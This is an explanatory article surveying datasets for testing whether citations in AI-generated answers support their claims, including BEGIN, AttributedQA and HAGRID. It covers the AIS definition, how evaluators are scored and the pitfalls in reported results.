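# Datasets for testing attribution in cited answers: ExpertQA, AttributedQA, LFQA, BEGIN, HAGRID and how they differ

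## What a dataset of cited answers contains and what it can test

Search engines and chatbots now answer many questions in a few sentences, with citations to web pages or documents. The citations let a reader check the answer, but only if the cited text supports the sentence it accompanies. Sometimes the text supports only half of the sentence or is about another subject. Researchers use the term "attribution" for whether a named piece of evidence supports a statement.

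Starting in 2021, several research groups had people read answers of this kind, compare each statement with its source and record a verdict. The published datasets can be used to calculate two different percentages, one for how often a search system cites properly and one for how well an automatic checker reproduces the human verdicts.

### One record, field by field

Suppose a user asks about a lighthouse and a system replies with two sentences, each with its own citation. A typical dataset stores this reply as two records.

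| Field | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Question | When did the Port Ellery lighthouse get electric light? | The same |
| Response | The Port Ellery lighthouse changed from oil to electric light in 1931. It has run without a keeper since 1984. | The same |
| Claim | The Port Ellery lighthouse changed from oil to electric light in 1931. | It has run without a keeper since 1984. |
| Evidence | In 1931 the harbour board wired the Port Ellery lighthouse and put its oil lamps into storage. | In the 1980s the board automated the Port Ellery lighthouse, and the last keeper left. |
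| Label | Supported | Not supported |

The response is everything the system wrote. The claim is the unit that people judge, usually one sentence. The evidence is the text they judge it against, which may be a paragraph, an excerpt copied from a web page, or several passages joined together. The label is their verdict. Here the second claim fails on one detail, the date, which the evidence narrows only to a decade.

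Seven datasets follow roughly this pattern:

- For BEGIN, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, collected chatbot replies together with the background text behind each one; they worked at the University of Alberta, Google and New York University.
- AttributedQA pairs short factual answers with Wikipedia paragraphs, and comes from a Google team, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*.
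- Stanford-GenSearch contains answers from four commercial search engines, which Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, audited at Stanford.
- AttrEval-GenSearch is a small set of answers from Microsoft's New Bing to hand-written queries, which Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, labelled themselves at Ohio State University.
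- At the University of Waterloo, Kamalloo, Jafari and colleagues (2023), in *HAGRID*, gave GPT-3.5 a question with relevant Wikipedia passages and had annotators check the cited answers it wrote.
- ExpertQA rests on specialists in 32 fields, whom Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *EXPERTQA*, of the universities of Pennsylvania and Washington, asked to write questions and then to judge the answers.
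- LFQA consists of paragraph-length answers to questions from a Reddit forum, and its makers at the University of Texas at Austin, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, now call it SALAD.

A year later Li, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionBench*, merged samples from all seven into one test.

The labels vary more than the other fields. Bohnet and colleagues use yes and no. Chen and colleagues add a grade for partial support, which would fit the second lighthouse claim. Yue and colleagues divide failures into "extrapolatory" claims, which the evidence lacks the information to support, and "contradictory" claims, which conflict with the evidence. The lighthouse claim is extrapolatory under their scheme.

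Li and colleagues treat two of the five fields, the question and the response, as optional because the verdict concerns only the claim and its evidence. But the second lighthouse claim begins with "It", and a checker given only the claim has to guess what that refers to.

### What counts as attributable

Most of these projects take their definition of attribution, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023; preprint 2021). Its central test is whether an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", where *s* is a statement and *P* is the evidence the system supplied with it.

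AIS applies only to statements that make sense in context and make a complete assertion, which excludes questions and commands. The formal version also fixes a time, because the meaning of a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" depends on the date.

Raters check the full meaning of a sentence, including what the context supplies. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a conversation is about George Harrison's first solo album, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". Raters then check the claim that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage with his birth date (February 1943) and the release date (November 1968) supports this claim even without giving his age, because AIS allows that much arithmetic.

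Raters answer two questions. They first see the response and any earlier conversation, without the source, and decide whether they can understand all of the information in the response. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at this stage because raters who can see it tend to excuse unclear wording and work out the meaning from the source. If raters can understand the response, they then see the source and decide whether it fully supports all of the information in the response. They answer no if even one detail is unsupported, if the wording is misleading, or if context is missing. In the original study, five people rated each example, and the majority answer was used.

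Raters can therefore disagree about how much a reader may infer from a source. One response in the study named an award that Ann Veneman had won. The source described the same award but called the winner only "she" and "veneman", and three of the five raters did not count it as support.

AIS does not measure whether a statement is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid that judgement and leave the quality of the source to separate measures. Their data include a true statement that fails. The question was which musical has the song "You'll Never Walk Alone", and the answer, the 1945 Rodgers and Hammerstein musical *Carousel*, was correct, including the year. But the attached passage, about the supporters of Liverpool football club, named the musical without its year, so the raters marked the answer as not attributable.

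An example that Yue and colleagues constructed shows that evidence can contradict a true claim or support a false one. The claim is that Paul was the apostle who had a thorn in his side, and the evidence is a Wikipedia passage that traces the phrase to Paul's Second Epistle to the Corinthians. They then changed "Paul" to "John" in the passage, so that it contradicts the claim, which is still true. The false claim that John had the thorn would count as attributable to the altered passage. Testing for truth as well requires a second label. ExpertQA has one, because its specialists rated the factual correctness of each claim separately from its support.

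### How a system comes by its citations

Two of the three main ways systems attach evidence to an answer are retrieve-then-read and post-hoc retrieval. A retrieve-then-read system searches with the user's question and passes the best results to a language model, which writes the answer from them. In post-hoc retrieval, the model first answers from what it learned in training, and the system then searches for text that supports the answer. Bohnet and colleagues combined the question and answer into one query for this search.

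In the remaining method, the model produces a web address from memory, without a search engine, as GPT-4 did for part of ExpertQA. The address may not work, so Malaviya and colleagues needed an extra label for broken links. Bohnet and colleagues tried a variant in which the model recalls the address of a Wikipedia page and a keyword-matching program picks a paragraph from that page.

AIS labels do not depend on the method used to find the evidence, so a "supported" label confirms that some source supports the statement but does not show where the model got it. Evidence that a search found after the answer was complete cannot have shaped that answer. Malaviya and colleagues call post-hoc citations "unfaithful" for this reason, but include them because language models and search engines are each strong on their own.

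### Scoring a system and scoring an evaluator

To score a system, people label a sample of its output, and the score is the share they judge supported. Bohnet and colleagues set *h*ᵢ to 1 if most raters mark answer *i* as attributable and 0 otherwise, so the score over *n* test questions is (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ) / *n*.

A tester can reuse a dataset's questions for a new system but has to obtain new labels. Each label applies to one claim and one piece of evidence, and a new system will write different sentences and cite different passages. Bohnet and colleagues explain that a longer answer key would hardly help, because several paragraphs may support the same answer and many questions have more than one defensible answer.

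Getting human verdicts on new answers costs money, about one dollar per example in the Stanford audit, according to Yue and colleagues. Researchers therefore build evaluators, which are models that predict whether evidence supports a claim. Old datasets are fully reusable for testing evaluators because the claims, evidence and human labels stay fixed. Anyone can run a new evaluator on them and count how often it matches the human labels. Dziri and colleagues built BEGIN for this purpose and call it "meta-evaluation".

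Many evaluators are natural language inference (NLI) models, which are trained on pairs of texts, a premise and a hypothesis, to predict whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. To test attribution, researchers use the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. AutoAIS, an automatic estimate of AIS, works this way. Bohnet and colleagues credit it to *RARR* (2022), a paper by Luyu Gao and colleagues on revising model-written text so that web sources support it. In the version Bohnet and colleagues used, an NLI model with 11 billion parameters scores each answer and its evidence between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as attributable. Averaging these verdicts over all questions gives an estimated system score without human raters. General-purpose language models can also judge whether evidence supports a claim if the prompt contains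 both and an instruction, and Yue and colleagues tested several this way.

Whether the estimate is reliable depends on the evaluator, and newer models are not always better. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) compares two NLI models, TRUE and its successor TrueTeacher, with human labels, repeating the comparison over 1,000 random samples of 150 examples. TRUE agreed more closely with the human labels.

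### Precision, recall and macro-F1

Suppose people have labelled 100 claims from one search engine, and an evaluator then judges the same claims. The numbers are invented.

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judged supported | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| People judged unsupported | 12 | 18 | 30 |

The 12 unsupported claims that the evaluator accepts are false positives, and the 7 supported claims that it rejects are false negatives. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are supported, 63 of 75, or 84%. Recall is the share of supported claims that the evaluator accepts, 63 of 70, or 90%. (Liu and colleagues use "citation precision" and "citation recall" to name two different scores, which are for search engines.) F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either is low. Here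 it is 0.87.

The same calculation for the unsupported claims gives a precision of 18 in 25, a recall of 18 in 30 and an F1 of only 0.65. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 0.76, and it weights both classes equally, however many claims each has. Equal weighting penalizes an evaluator that accepts every claim. Such an evaluator would agree with people on 70 of the 100 claims, but its F1 on the unsupported claims would be zero and its macro-F1 would be 0.41.

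So one table gives a system score of 70%, an estimated system score of 75% (the evaluator accepted 75 claims) and a macro-F1 of 76%. The first two describe the search engine, and the macro-F1 describes the evaluator.

An evaluator can estimate a system's score accurately and still get many individual verdicts wrong. If it had wrongly accepted 12 claims and wrongly rejected 12, its estimate would have been exactly 70%, with 24 verdicts wrong. Bohnet and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. Across their systems, AutoAIS scores and human ratings had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is perfect, but the correlation on individual questions was much lower and varied from system to system. They recommend AutoAIS for comparing systems during development and warn against reading much into single verdicts. Errors also don't always cancel out. In *RARR*, the human and automatic scores had a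 correlation of 0.74, and AutoAIS tended to pass sentences that people had rejected.

Half of the claims in AttributionBench are supported because Li and colleagues selected them to balance the labels, so the proportion doesn't show how often any search engine's claims are supported. An evaluator that guessed at random would get a macro-F1 of about 50% on such a set, which is the baseline for judging a reported 70% or 80%.

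## Short texts checked against one passage: BEGIN and AttributedQA

BEGIN and AttributedQA are the oldest of the seven datasets. In both, a rater reads only one short text and one passage and decides whether the passage supports the text. In BEGIN the text is a chatbot's turn in a conversation, and in AttributedQA it is an answer, often only a few words long, to a question someone typed into Google.

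Dziri and colleagues tested eight automatic metrics on BEGIN and found them unreliable. On AttributedQA, Bohnet and colleagues found that AutoAIS scores followed human ratings closely across the systems they compared. These findings can both be true because a metric on BEGIN has to be accurate on individual replies, whereas AutoAIS only needed accurate averages for each system.

### How Dziri and colleagues built BEGIN

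BEGIN covers knowledge-grounded dialogue, in which a chatbot receives the conversation so far and a piece of background text, called the knowledge snippet, and writes the next turn. The chatbot does not find or choose its own source, so raters only have to consider the snippet as evidence.

Dziri and colleagues started from three existing collections of human conversations, whose snippets differ a lot in length.

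| Collection | What people talk about | Average snippet |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Many subjects, with one speaker drawing on Wikipedia | 27 words |
| CMU-DoG | Films, with text from the film's Wikipedia article | 215 words |
| TopicalChat | Broad topics such as sport and politics, with articles and collected facts | 271 words |

The replies in BEGIN come from four language models, each trained separately on three collections of conversations. GPT2 and T5 are general-purpose models from 2019. DoHA has an extra attention component that processes the background snippet separately from the conversation. CTRL-DIALOG is trained on replies with tags that record, for example, how closely the wording of each reply matches its snippet. When the model writes new replies, the tags steer it towards the snippet. The twelve resulting chatbots wrote 12,288 replies.

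Three raters judged each reply against its snippet and chose one of three labels. Suppose the snippet is the lighthouse sentence from the earlier example: "In 1931 the harbour board wired the Port Ellery lighthouse and put its oil lamps into storage."

| Label | Meaning | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| Fully attributable | The snippet supports all the information in the reply | It went electric in the early thirties. |
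| Not attributable | At least some of the information lacks support, whether or not it is true | It went electric in 1931, before any other lighthouse on that coast. |
| Generic | The reply is too vague or empty to check | Sorry, I'm not sure about that. |

BEGIN has a generic label because people and chatbots often say things that make no claim anyone could check. With only two labels, raters would have to call these replies either unattributable, which would lower a chatbot's score for admitting that it had no answer, or attributable, which would let a chatbot get a perfect score by never giving any information. Anyone who reduces BEGIN to two classes has to decide what to do with the generic replies, as Li and colleagues did when they merged it into AttributionBench.

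The first version of BEGIN, from 2021, separated replies that contradict the snippet, replies that are relevant but add unsupported information ("hallucinations") and replies that are off topic. The final version, from 2022, puts all three into the unattributable class because Dziri and colleagues found the borders between them hard to define and annotate. For example, a reply that the board "sold the oil lamps in 1931" adds a sale that the snippet does not mention, and it also conflicts with the lamps being in storage. One rater might call this a hallucination and another a contradiction, while both agree that the snippet does not support it. Because the final version merges these classes, it cannot test whether an evaluator can tell a contradiction from a mere lack of support.

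About 70% of the replies were unattributable, so an evaluator that rejected every reply would agree with the raters about 70% of the time. The rate for CTRL-DIALOG was much lower, at 30.8%. This gap between the models means that a reply's style is a clue to its label. An evaluator can score higher on BEGIN by favouring replies that stay close to the snippet, as CTRL-DIALOG's tags encourage, without checking what the replies assert.

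### Eight metrics on BEGIN

The eight metrics fall into four families. The simplest count the words a reply shares with the snippet. Others compare numerical representations of the two texts, so "film" and "movie" count as close. Q² generates questions from the reply, answers them from the snippet and checks whether the answers match. The rest are NLI models.

Word counts show most clearly what can go wrong. Overlap F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts. The lighthouse snippet has 17 words, and two invented replies get these scores:

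| Reply | Supported? | Words | Shared words | Overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It went electric in the early thirties. | Yes | 7 | 2 | 0.17 |
| In 1931 the harbour board wired the Port Ellery lighthouse and sold its oil lamps. | No | 15 | 14 | 0.88 |

The supported reply is a paraphrase and gets a very low score. The unsupported one copies almost everything but changes the one detail that matters, and it gets a high score.

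Dziri and colleagues found that the metrics did not reliably separate supported paraphrases from unsupported replies, and that they gave too much credit to unsupported replies that copied from the snippet. These errors have little effect on a metric's overall score, because copying and support usually occur together. A metric can therefore score well on the whole dataset but fail on the replies that would be worth checking by hand.

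The metrics also did substantially worse when the source was long. For word overlap, this is partly arithmetic. If a chatbot copies 15 words exactly from a 27-word snippet, the overlap F1 is 0.71. If the snippet has 271 words, the F1 is 0.10, although the support is just as good, so no single threshold works for both. NLI models have a different problem, because much of their training data consists of pairs of single sentences.

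The three collections also differ in subject and style, so a comparison between them cannot isolate the effect of length. But Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) found a similar decline in other material when they compared 12 metrics on 11 datasets in *TRUE*. The three best metrics, including one designed for long documents, all did worse when the source was longer than 200 words, though two of them still did fairly well on sources of more than 500 words.

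### Scores on the older copy of BEGIN

Some published scores "on BEGIN" use the dataset's first version, which contains different texts. In that version, the replies came from two chatbots trained only on Wizard of Wikipedia, and raters judged each sentence of a reply separately. Honovich and colleagues used 836 of these sentences. They counted fully supported sentences as consistent and all others, including generic ones, as inconsistent. Under this scheme, 33.7% of the sentences counted as supported.

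They report ROC AUC, the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen supported text higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. The values here are multiplied by 100, so guessing gives 50. Unlike F1, ROC AUC needs no threshold.

| Metric | How it works | Older BEGIN | Average over nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap F1 | Shared words | 86.4 | 63.8 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of word representations | 87.9 | 71.4 |
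| Q² | Questions and answers | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| NLI model | Whether the text follows from the source | 82.6 | 81.5 |

On average, the NLI model scores far higher than the word-overlap count, but on BEGIN the word-overlap count scores higher. BEGIN was the only one of the 11 datasets on which such a simple metric scored above 80. Honovich and colleagues looked for the reason and found an unusually large difference in overlap between BEGIN's supported and unsupported texts. On PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs whose makers swapped words to keep overlap high in both classes, the same count scored 51.1, which is close to guessing.

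This fits what Dziri and colleagues found on the final version. Copying is a good predictor of support in this sort of data, so a metric that detects only copying can still score in the eighties. Reports of an evaluator's score on BEGIN should also give the score of a plain word count, because an 85 doesn't show much if counting words gives 86.

Some of the older copy's labels also appear to be wrong. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four language models relabel a sample of 160 examples. The models' combined verdict differed from the original label in 55 of them (34.4%). Two of the researchers then judged these 55 without seeing either label, and discussed any they disagreed on. They concluded that about 34 of the 160 original labels (21.2%) were wrong, the highest rate among the four datasets they checked. They estimated that at least 15.8% of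 the labels in the whole older copy are wrong.

In one of the errors, the snippet describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic Party's nominee for president in 2016. The chatbot wrote "She is the nominee in 2016", and the original label was "inconsistent".

Since the researchers reread only the disputed examples, they could not find errors that the language models shared with the original raters. With the corrected labels, GPT-4's ROC AUC over the four datasets together rose from 81 to 93, and it moved from third place to first among nine models. A small model that had trained on the uncorrected labels fell from second place to eighth. These figures do not apply to the 12,288 replies in the final version, which have their own labels, but they are a reason to check which copy a score comes from and to be cautious about differences of a few points.

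### What BEGIN can test now

Researchers still cite BEGIN, including in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), an audit of attribution metrics across datasets. But its replies come from small models that predate ChatGPT, which limits what a good result on it can mean.

BEGIN works best as a minimum requirement. If an evaluator accepts a sentence in which a small model copied a snippet and changed one fact, there is little reason to trust it with a current system's more fluent text. Passing the test is much weaker evidence about an evaluator than failing it. By early 2024, Li and colleagues had further trained the NLI model behind AutoAIS on other attribution datasets, and it reached a macro-F1 of 91.5 on a sample of 436 BEGIN replies. GPT-4 scored 77.5 and mostly erred by accepting unsupported replies. With scores as high as 91.5 and some labels probably wrong, the dataset leaves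 little room to rank good evaluators.

Splitting the data is more useful than computing one overall figure. A tester can calculate the word overlap between each reply and its snippet, then look separately at supported replies with low overlap and unsupported replies with high overlap, where word matching gives the wrong answer. The three collections also allow separate scores for snippets of about 27 words and snippets of more than 200.

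BEGIN has been public since 2021, so a recent language model may have been trained on its replies and labels. Nahum and colleagues point out that a model that had memorized a dataset would tend to repeat its label errors. On BEGIN, this would inflate the model's score.

The dataset contains no search results, because the snippet came with the conversation, so it cannot be used to test how an evaluator handles a passage that a search engine picked badly. Each reply has only one snippet, which rules out claims that need two sources. The 70% rate of unattributable replies describes chatbots from 2021, so it is not a reliable guide to current ones.

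### The AttributedQA task

Unlike BEGIN, AttributedQA requires the system to choose a source. Given a question, the system returns an answer and a pointer to one paragraph. Bohnet and colleagues write this as *g*(*x*) = (*a*, *c*), where *g* is the system, *x* the question, *a* the answer and *c* a paragraph from a fixed set.

One of their examples is the question "what is the order of the netflix marvel shows?" The system answered with a list of six series, from *Daredevil* to *The Punisher*, and cited a paragraph about the deal between Marvel and Netflix. The paragraph gives the years of each series and identifies the spin-off, but it does not contain the list itself, so a rater has to work out whether the list follows from it.

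Bohnet and colleagues took AttributedQA's questions from the part of the Natural Questions validation set that has short answers. Natural Questions is a collection of real queries to Google. The paragraphs come from a copy of Wikipedia saved on October 13, 2021. Because that copy never changes, a later group can run a different system over the same text and know that any difference in scores comes from the system or the raters.

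Natural Questions includes one supporting paragraph for each answer. Annotators for a later project, KILT, looked for more and raised the average to 1.57. Even a longer list would miss many valid answer-paragraph pairs, so Bohnet and colleagues had people rate what each system returned.

Five raters, trained with feedback until they performed well, judged each result. They read each answer with its question, because an answer like "230 million years ago" makes no claim without the question, which asked when the first dinosaurs lived. An evaluator also needs the question, unless someone first rewrites the answer as a sentence, as Li and colleagues did for AttributionBench.

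The system score is the share introduced earlier, with the raters written into the formula:

*E*[*g*] = (1/*n*) × Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ, *g*(*x*ᵢ), *r*ᵢ)

Here *h* is again the majority verdict, 1 or 0, and *r*ᵢ is the pool of raters for question *i*. Bohnet and colleagues include the raters because they treat them, like the questions, as a random draw, and another pool might have decided some cases differently.

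AttributedQA tested each system on 1,000 randomly chosen questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. For two systems with independent samples, a difference of less than about four points could easily be due to chance.

They contrast their procedure with the evaluation of GopherCite, an earlier system that answers from Google results and quotes its evidence. GopherCite's raters saw 307 questions and skipped items on many of them, and the evaluation kept 115. The published accuracy was 80%. Without knowing why the raters skipped the others, a reader cannot tell whether the 115 were the easy ones.

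### Results by architecture

Bohnet and colleagues compared many variants of the methods described earlier. These are the best of each kind:

- **Retrieve-then-read.** A search model called GTR finds 50 paragraphs by comparing numerical representations of the question and the text, and a further model puts them in a better order. A reader model with 3 billion parameters writes the answer from the top paragraph, which the system then cites.
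- **Post-hoc retrieval.** PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, answers from memory after seeing 64 example questions similar to the new one. GTR then searches with the question and answer, and the system cites the highest-ranked paragraph that contains the answer.
- **Low-resource.** This is also post-hoc retrieval with PaLM, but the 64 examples are the only training questions it uses, and a keyword search program, BM25, takes the place of GTR.
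- **Model as retriever.** A further-trained PaLM writes the answer and the page address, and BM25 picks the paragraph.

The results are percentages. Exact match, the older way of scoring such systems, compares the answer only with a list of reference answers, not with the paragraph.

| System | Exact match | AutoAIS | AIS (human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve-then-read | 41.1 | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Retrieve-then-read, paragraph chosen by AutoAIS | 53.3 | – | 71.4 |
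| Post-hoc retrieval | 49.5 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Post-hoc retrieval, paragraph chosen by AutoAIS | 49.5 | – | 59.0 |
| Low-resource | 39.5 | 41.9 | 48.6 |
| Model as retriever | 50.1 | 41.5 | 46.0 |

Among the plain systems, retrieve-then-read leads by about ten points, even though its reader is less than a hundredth the size of PaLM. But it had an advantage because its search and reader models were trained on the whole Natural Questions training set, and the test questions come from the same collection. Bohnet and colleagues leave open how well the method would do on other questions or with much less training data.

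Search quality matters a great deal. The best retrieve-then-read system with GTR and the best one with BM25 differed by 17 points of AIS.

An AIS failure does not show which part of the system went wrong. The model may have given an answer that nothing in Wikipedia supports, or the system may have cited the wrong paragraph for a good answer. The post-hoc results partly separate these cases. When AutoAIS chose among the 50 paragraphs, the answers stayed the same and AIS rose from 55.6 to 59.0. So for some answers, the search had already found a supporting paragraph, but the system had cited a different one.

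### Why exact match is a poor substitute

The model that wrote its own web addresses had a higher exact-match score than the two plain systems with the best AIS scores, but human raters gave it the lowest score. Across all variants, the correlation between exact match and AIS was only 0.45.

One reason is that exact match takes no account of the paragraph. Three versions of the retrieve-then-read system, with the same search model, show the effect:

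| Reader uses | System cites | Exact match | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top paragraph | The same paragraph | 41.1 | 65.5 |
| The top 50 paragraphs | The top paragraph | 53.3 | 51.0 |
| The top 50 paragraphs | The highest-ranked paragraph that contains the answer | 53.3 | 63.3 |

The reader matches the reference answer more often when it has 50 paragraphs to draw on. But the answer may then come from the thirtieth paragraph while the system cites the first, and AIS falls by more than 14 points. Citing a paragraph that contains the answer recovers most of the loss. The last two rows have the same exact-match score because their answers are identical.

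The reference answers are another cause. Bohnet and colleagues read through the disagreements and found three typical problems:

| Question | Reference answer | System's answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does Marge's voice on *The Simpsons*? | Julie Deborah Kavner | Julie Kavner | The wording differs |
| When did Clemson last win the national championship? | 2016 | 2018 | The reference is out of date |
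| Where did the tea in the Boston Tea Party come from? | England, or the East India Company | China | The question has several valid answers |

Exact match counted all three answers as wrong, although in each case the system had cited a paragraph that supports its answer. The scores also depend on the saved copy of Wikipedia. In the Clemson example, the answer "2018" is right according to a text from 2021, and the label would not change if Clemson won a later title.

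### Why AutoAIS tracks systems better than answers

AutoAIS had a correlation of 0.96 with human ratings across systems but a much lower one on single questions, partly because errors cancel out across questions. However, the correlation across systems can be high even if errors don't cancel out.

Suppose an evaluator wrongly accepts a share *u* of the unsupported answers and wrongly rejects a share *v* of the supported ones. For a system whose true score is *p*, the estimated score is

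*p*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *p*)*u* = *u* + (1 − *u* − *v*)*p*

This is linear in *p*. If *u* and *v* are the same for every system and add up to less than 1, the estimated scores have a correlation of 1 with the true ones, apart from sampling error. With both at 20%, a system with a true score of 30% gets 38%, and one with 70% gets 62%, so the systems are ranked correctly even though one verdict in five is wrong. For individual answers from a system with a true score of 50%, the correlation between the verdicts and the true labels would be only 0.6.

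Honovich and colleagues therefore object to judging metrics by their correlation across systems, and recommend measures at the level of single examples.

The straight line depends on equal error rates, and Bohnet and colleagues' scores suggest that AutoAIS did not treat all systems alike. In every variant that used BM25 to pick the paragraph, AutoAIS was 2.3 to 7.0 points lower than the human score. In the variants with GTR, it ranged from 0.8 points above the human score to 3.2 below. Two post-hoc systems differed only in the search program, and each cited the top result. The one with GTR led by 4.3 points on AutoAIS (44.2 against 39.9) but by only 0.5 in the human ratings (47.4 against 46.9). Someone who relied on AutoAIS would have concluded that GTR clearly improved the citations.

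AutoAIS is reasonable for telling a system that scores 50% from one that scores 65%. Human ratings are still necessary for differences of a few points, particularly between systems that find their paragraphs in different ways.

### What happens when AutoAIS chooses the paragraph

Bohnet and colleagues deliberately left AutoAIS scores out of the results table for the two systems that use AutoAIS to choose which paragraph to cite. These systems score all 50 retrieved paragraphs with AutoAIS and cite the one with the highest score, so the same metric would be used both to select the paragraph and to grade the result.

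The problem grows with the number of paragraphs. Say an evaluator wrongly accepts only 1% of unsupportive paragraphs, and that its errors are independent. For an answer that none of 50 paragraphs supports, the chance that it accepts at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Picking the highest score means picking that paragraph, and the same evaluator will accept it again when it grades the system. (Real errors are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration.)

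The selection raised human ratings by 5.9 points for retrieve-then-read and 3.4 for post-hoc retrieval. It also caused the expected distortion: people rated the two systems lower than their AutoAIS scores would suggest, judging by the other systems. Bohnet and colleagues ask anyone who builds an automatic evaluator into a system to disclose this and to measure the result with something else. The same applies to training a system on AutoAIS scores, which they suggest for future work.

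### What AttributedQA suits and what it leaves out

AttributedQA is a good choice for testing an evaluator on short factual answers, each paired with one paragraph. Each human verdict is based on five raters. The published data include the systems' answers with both human and automatic ratings, so researchers can check an evaluator's verdicts on single answers as well as its ranking of the systems. The systems' human scores range from 26% to 71%, which is wide enough for the ranking to be informative.

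The data can also be used to train or adjust an evaluator. Bohnet and colleagues suggest reusing the human ratings when a new system returns an answer and paragraph that people have already rated. A new system's score is comparable only if the system cites paragraphs from the 2021 copy of Wikipedia, so the test in its current form cannot be used on a search engine that cites live web pages.

The dataset contains no long answers, so nobody had to decide which sentences of an answer need a citation, or whether two sources together support a claim that neither supports alone. All the questions are in English and all the evidence is from an encyclopedia, so the raters never evaluated forum posts, shop pages or scientific articles.

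Bohnet and colleagues knew that these were simplifications. They hypothesized that progress on short answers would carry over to longer ones, since a long answer is largely a series of statements that each need support. The evidence so far is discouraging for automatic evaluators. In 2024, Li and colleagues ran the NLI model behind AutoAIS on their samples without further training. It reached a macro-F1 of 85.2 on AttributedQA but 54.5 on the specialists' questions and answers in ExpertQA, which is only slightly better than guessing.

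## Answers written from supplied documents: HAGRID and LFQA

The answers in HAGRID and LFQA are full sentences or paragraphs, and researchers put the source text into the model's prompt. For HAGRID, Kamalloo and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only passages that a person had already marked as relevant to the question. For LFQA, Chen and colleagues varied the documents, from good ones to none, to see how the answers changed. HAGRID therefore mostly shows the errors a model makes when it has relevant passages, while LFQA also contains many sentences from models that never saw the documents.

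### From a Wikipedia question to a cited answer

HAGRID takes its questions and passages from the English part of MIRACL, a collection for testing search systems in 18 languages. As *Making a MIRACL* (2022) describes, annotators read a short extract from the opening of a random Wikipedia article and wrote questions that the extract did not answer. They wrote the questions before seeing any search results, so Wikipedia might not answer some of them. A search system then fetched ten passages for each question, and annotators marked each passage as relevant or not.

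Kamalloo and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 each question with all of its relevant passages, which they call quotes, and no others. Each question had nearly three quotes on average. They asked for a brief answer with bracketed references and gave no sample answers. They tried several prompts, hoping for both short and long answers. The results did not differ much, but many questions ended up with more than one answer. If the data is split again, splitting it by question prevents near-copies of the same answer, which could otherwise end up in both the training and the test set.

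Four trained annotators then judged the answers for informativeness and attributability. An answer is informative if at least one of its sentences gives a useful response to the question. It is attributable if the quotes it cites support it. Judging attributability took three to five times as long because annotators had to read every cited quote, and the budget did not cover this for all the answers.

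| | Training set | Development set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,922 | 716 | 2,638 |
| Answers | 3,214 | 1,318 | 4,532 |
| Informative answers | 2,704 | 1,179 | 3,883 |
| Answers judged for attribution | 754 | 1,157 | 1,911 |
| Attributable answers | 547 (73%) | 826 (71%) | 1,373 (72%) |

More than half of the answers have no attribution label, including over three quarters of those in the training set. A missing label does not mean that an answer failed. The development set is better for testing because annotators judged 88% of its answers.

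Two published figures about HAGRID are wrong. The HAGRID paper's conclusion puts uninformative answers at around 40%, but the paper's own counts give 14%. *An Evaluation Framework for Attributed Information Retrieval using Large Language Models* (Djeddal, Erbacher and colleagues, 2024) lists 754 training answers as attributable, but 754 is the number that annotators judged, whether attributable or not.

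### What an answer needs to pass

One HAGRID question is about Octavia E. Butler's first novel. GPT-3.5 answered *Patternmaster* (1976) and called it the first instalment in her Patternist series. The cited quote confirms the title and year, but it also says the book became the last instalment in the series' internal chronology. The annotators passed the answer, presumably because they took "first" to mean first published. A stricter reader could have called the wording misleading, which is a reason to fail an answer under AIS.

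Annotators worked sentence by sentence and followed three rules:

- If a sentence cites several quotes, every one of them must contain enough evidence for the sentence.
- An answer passes only if all of its sentences pass.
- A sentence without a citation goes together with the next sentence that has one, and annotators judge the two as a unit.

The last rule can fail a good answer because of where a citation is placed. Suppose passage A reports that the harbour board installed electric light in the Port Ellery lighthouse in 1931, and passage B reports that the last keeper left in the 1980s. An answer gives both facts in two sentences and cites only B, at the end. The joined unit fails because B does not mention electric light. The same answer would pass if it cited A after the first sentence. The rule also doesn't specify how to treat an uncited sentence at the end of an answer.

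An answer passes only if all its sentences do, so the 72% is lower than the share of passing sentences would be. If each sentence in a two-sentence answer independently has an 85% chance of passing, the whole answer has a 72% chance. HAGRID's figure is therefore not comparable with sentence-level figures such as those in LFQA.

GPT-3.5 often attached more citations than a sentence needed. Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2025), in *Think Before You Attribute*, reviewed all 7,702 sentences by hand and found, for instance, four citations for the statement that the Earth's atmosphere contains 21% oxygen. Another sentence gave the atomic number of mercury with no citation, and another was only a bibliography entry for Cairns Airport. Some sentences appeared more than once with different citations.

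| Citations per sentence | In HAGRID | After the clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 403 |
| One | 5,455 | 6,140 |
| Two or more | 1,533 | 765 |
| Total | 7,702 | 7,308 |

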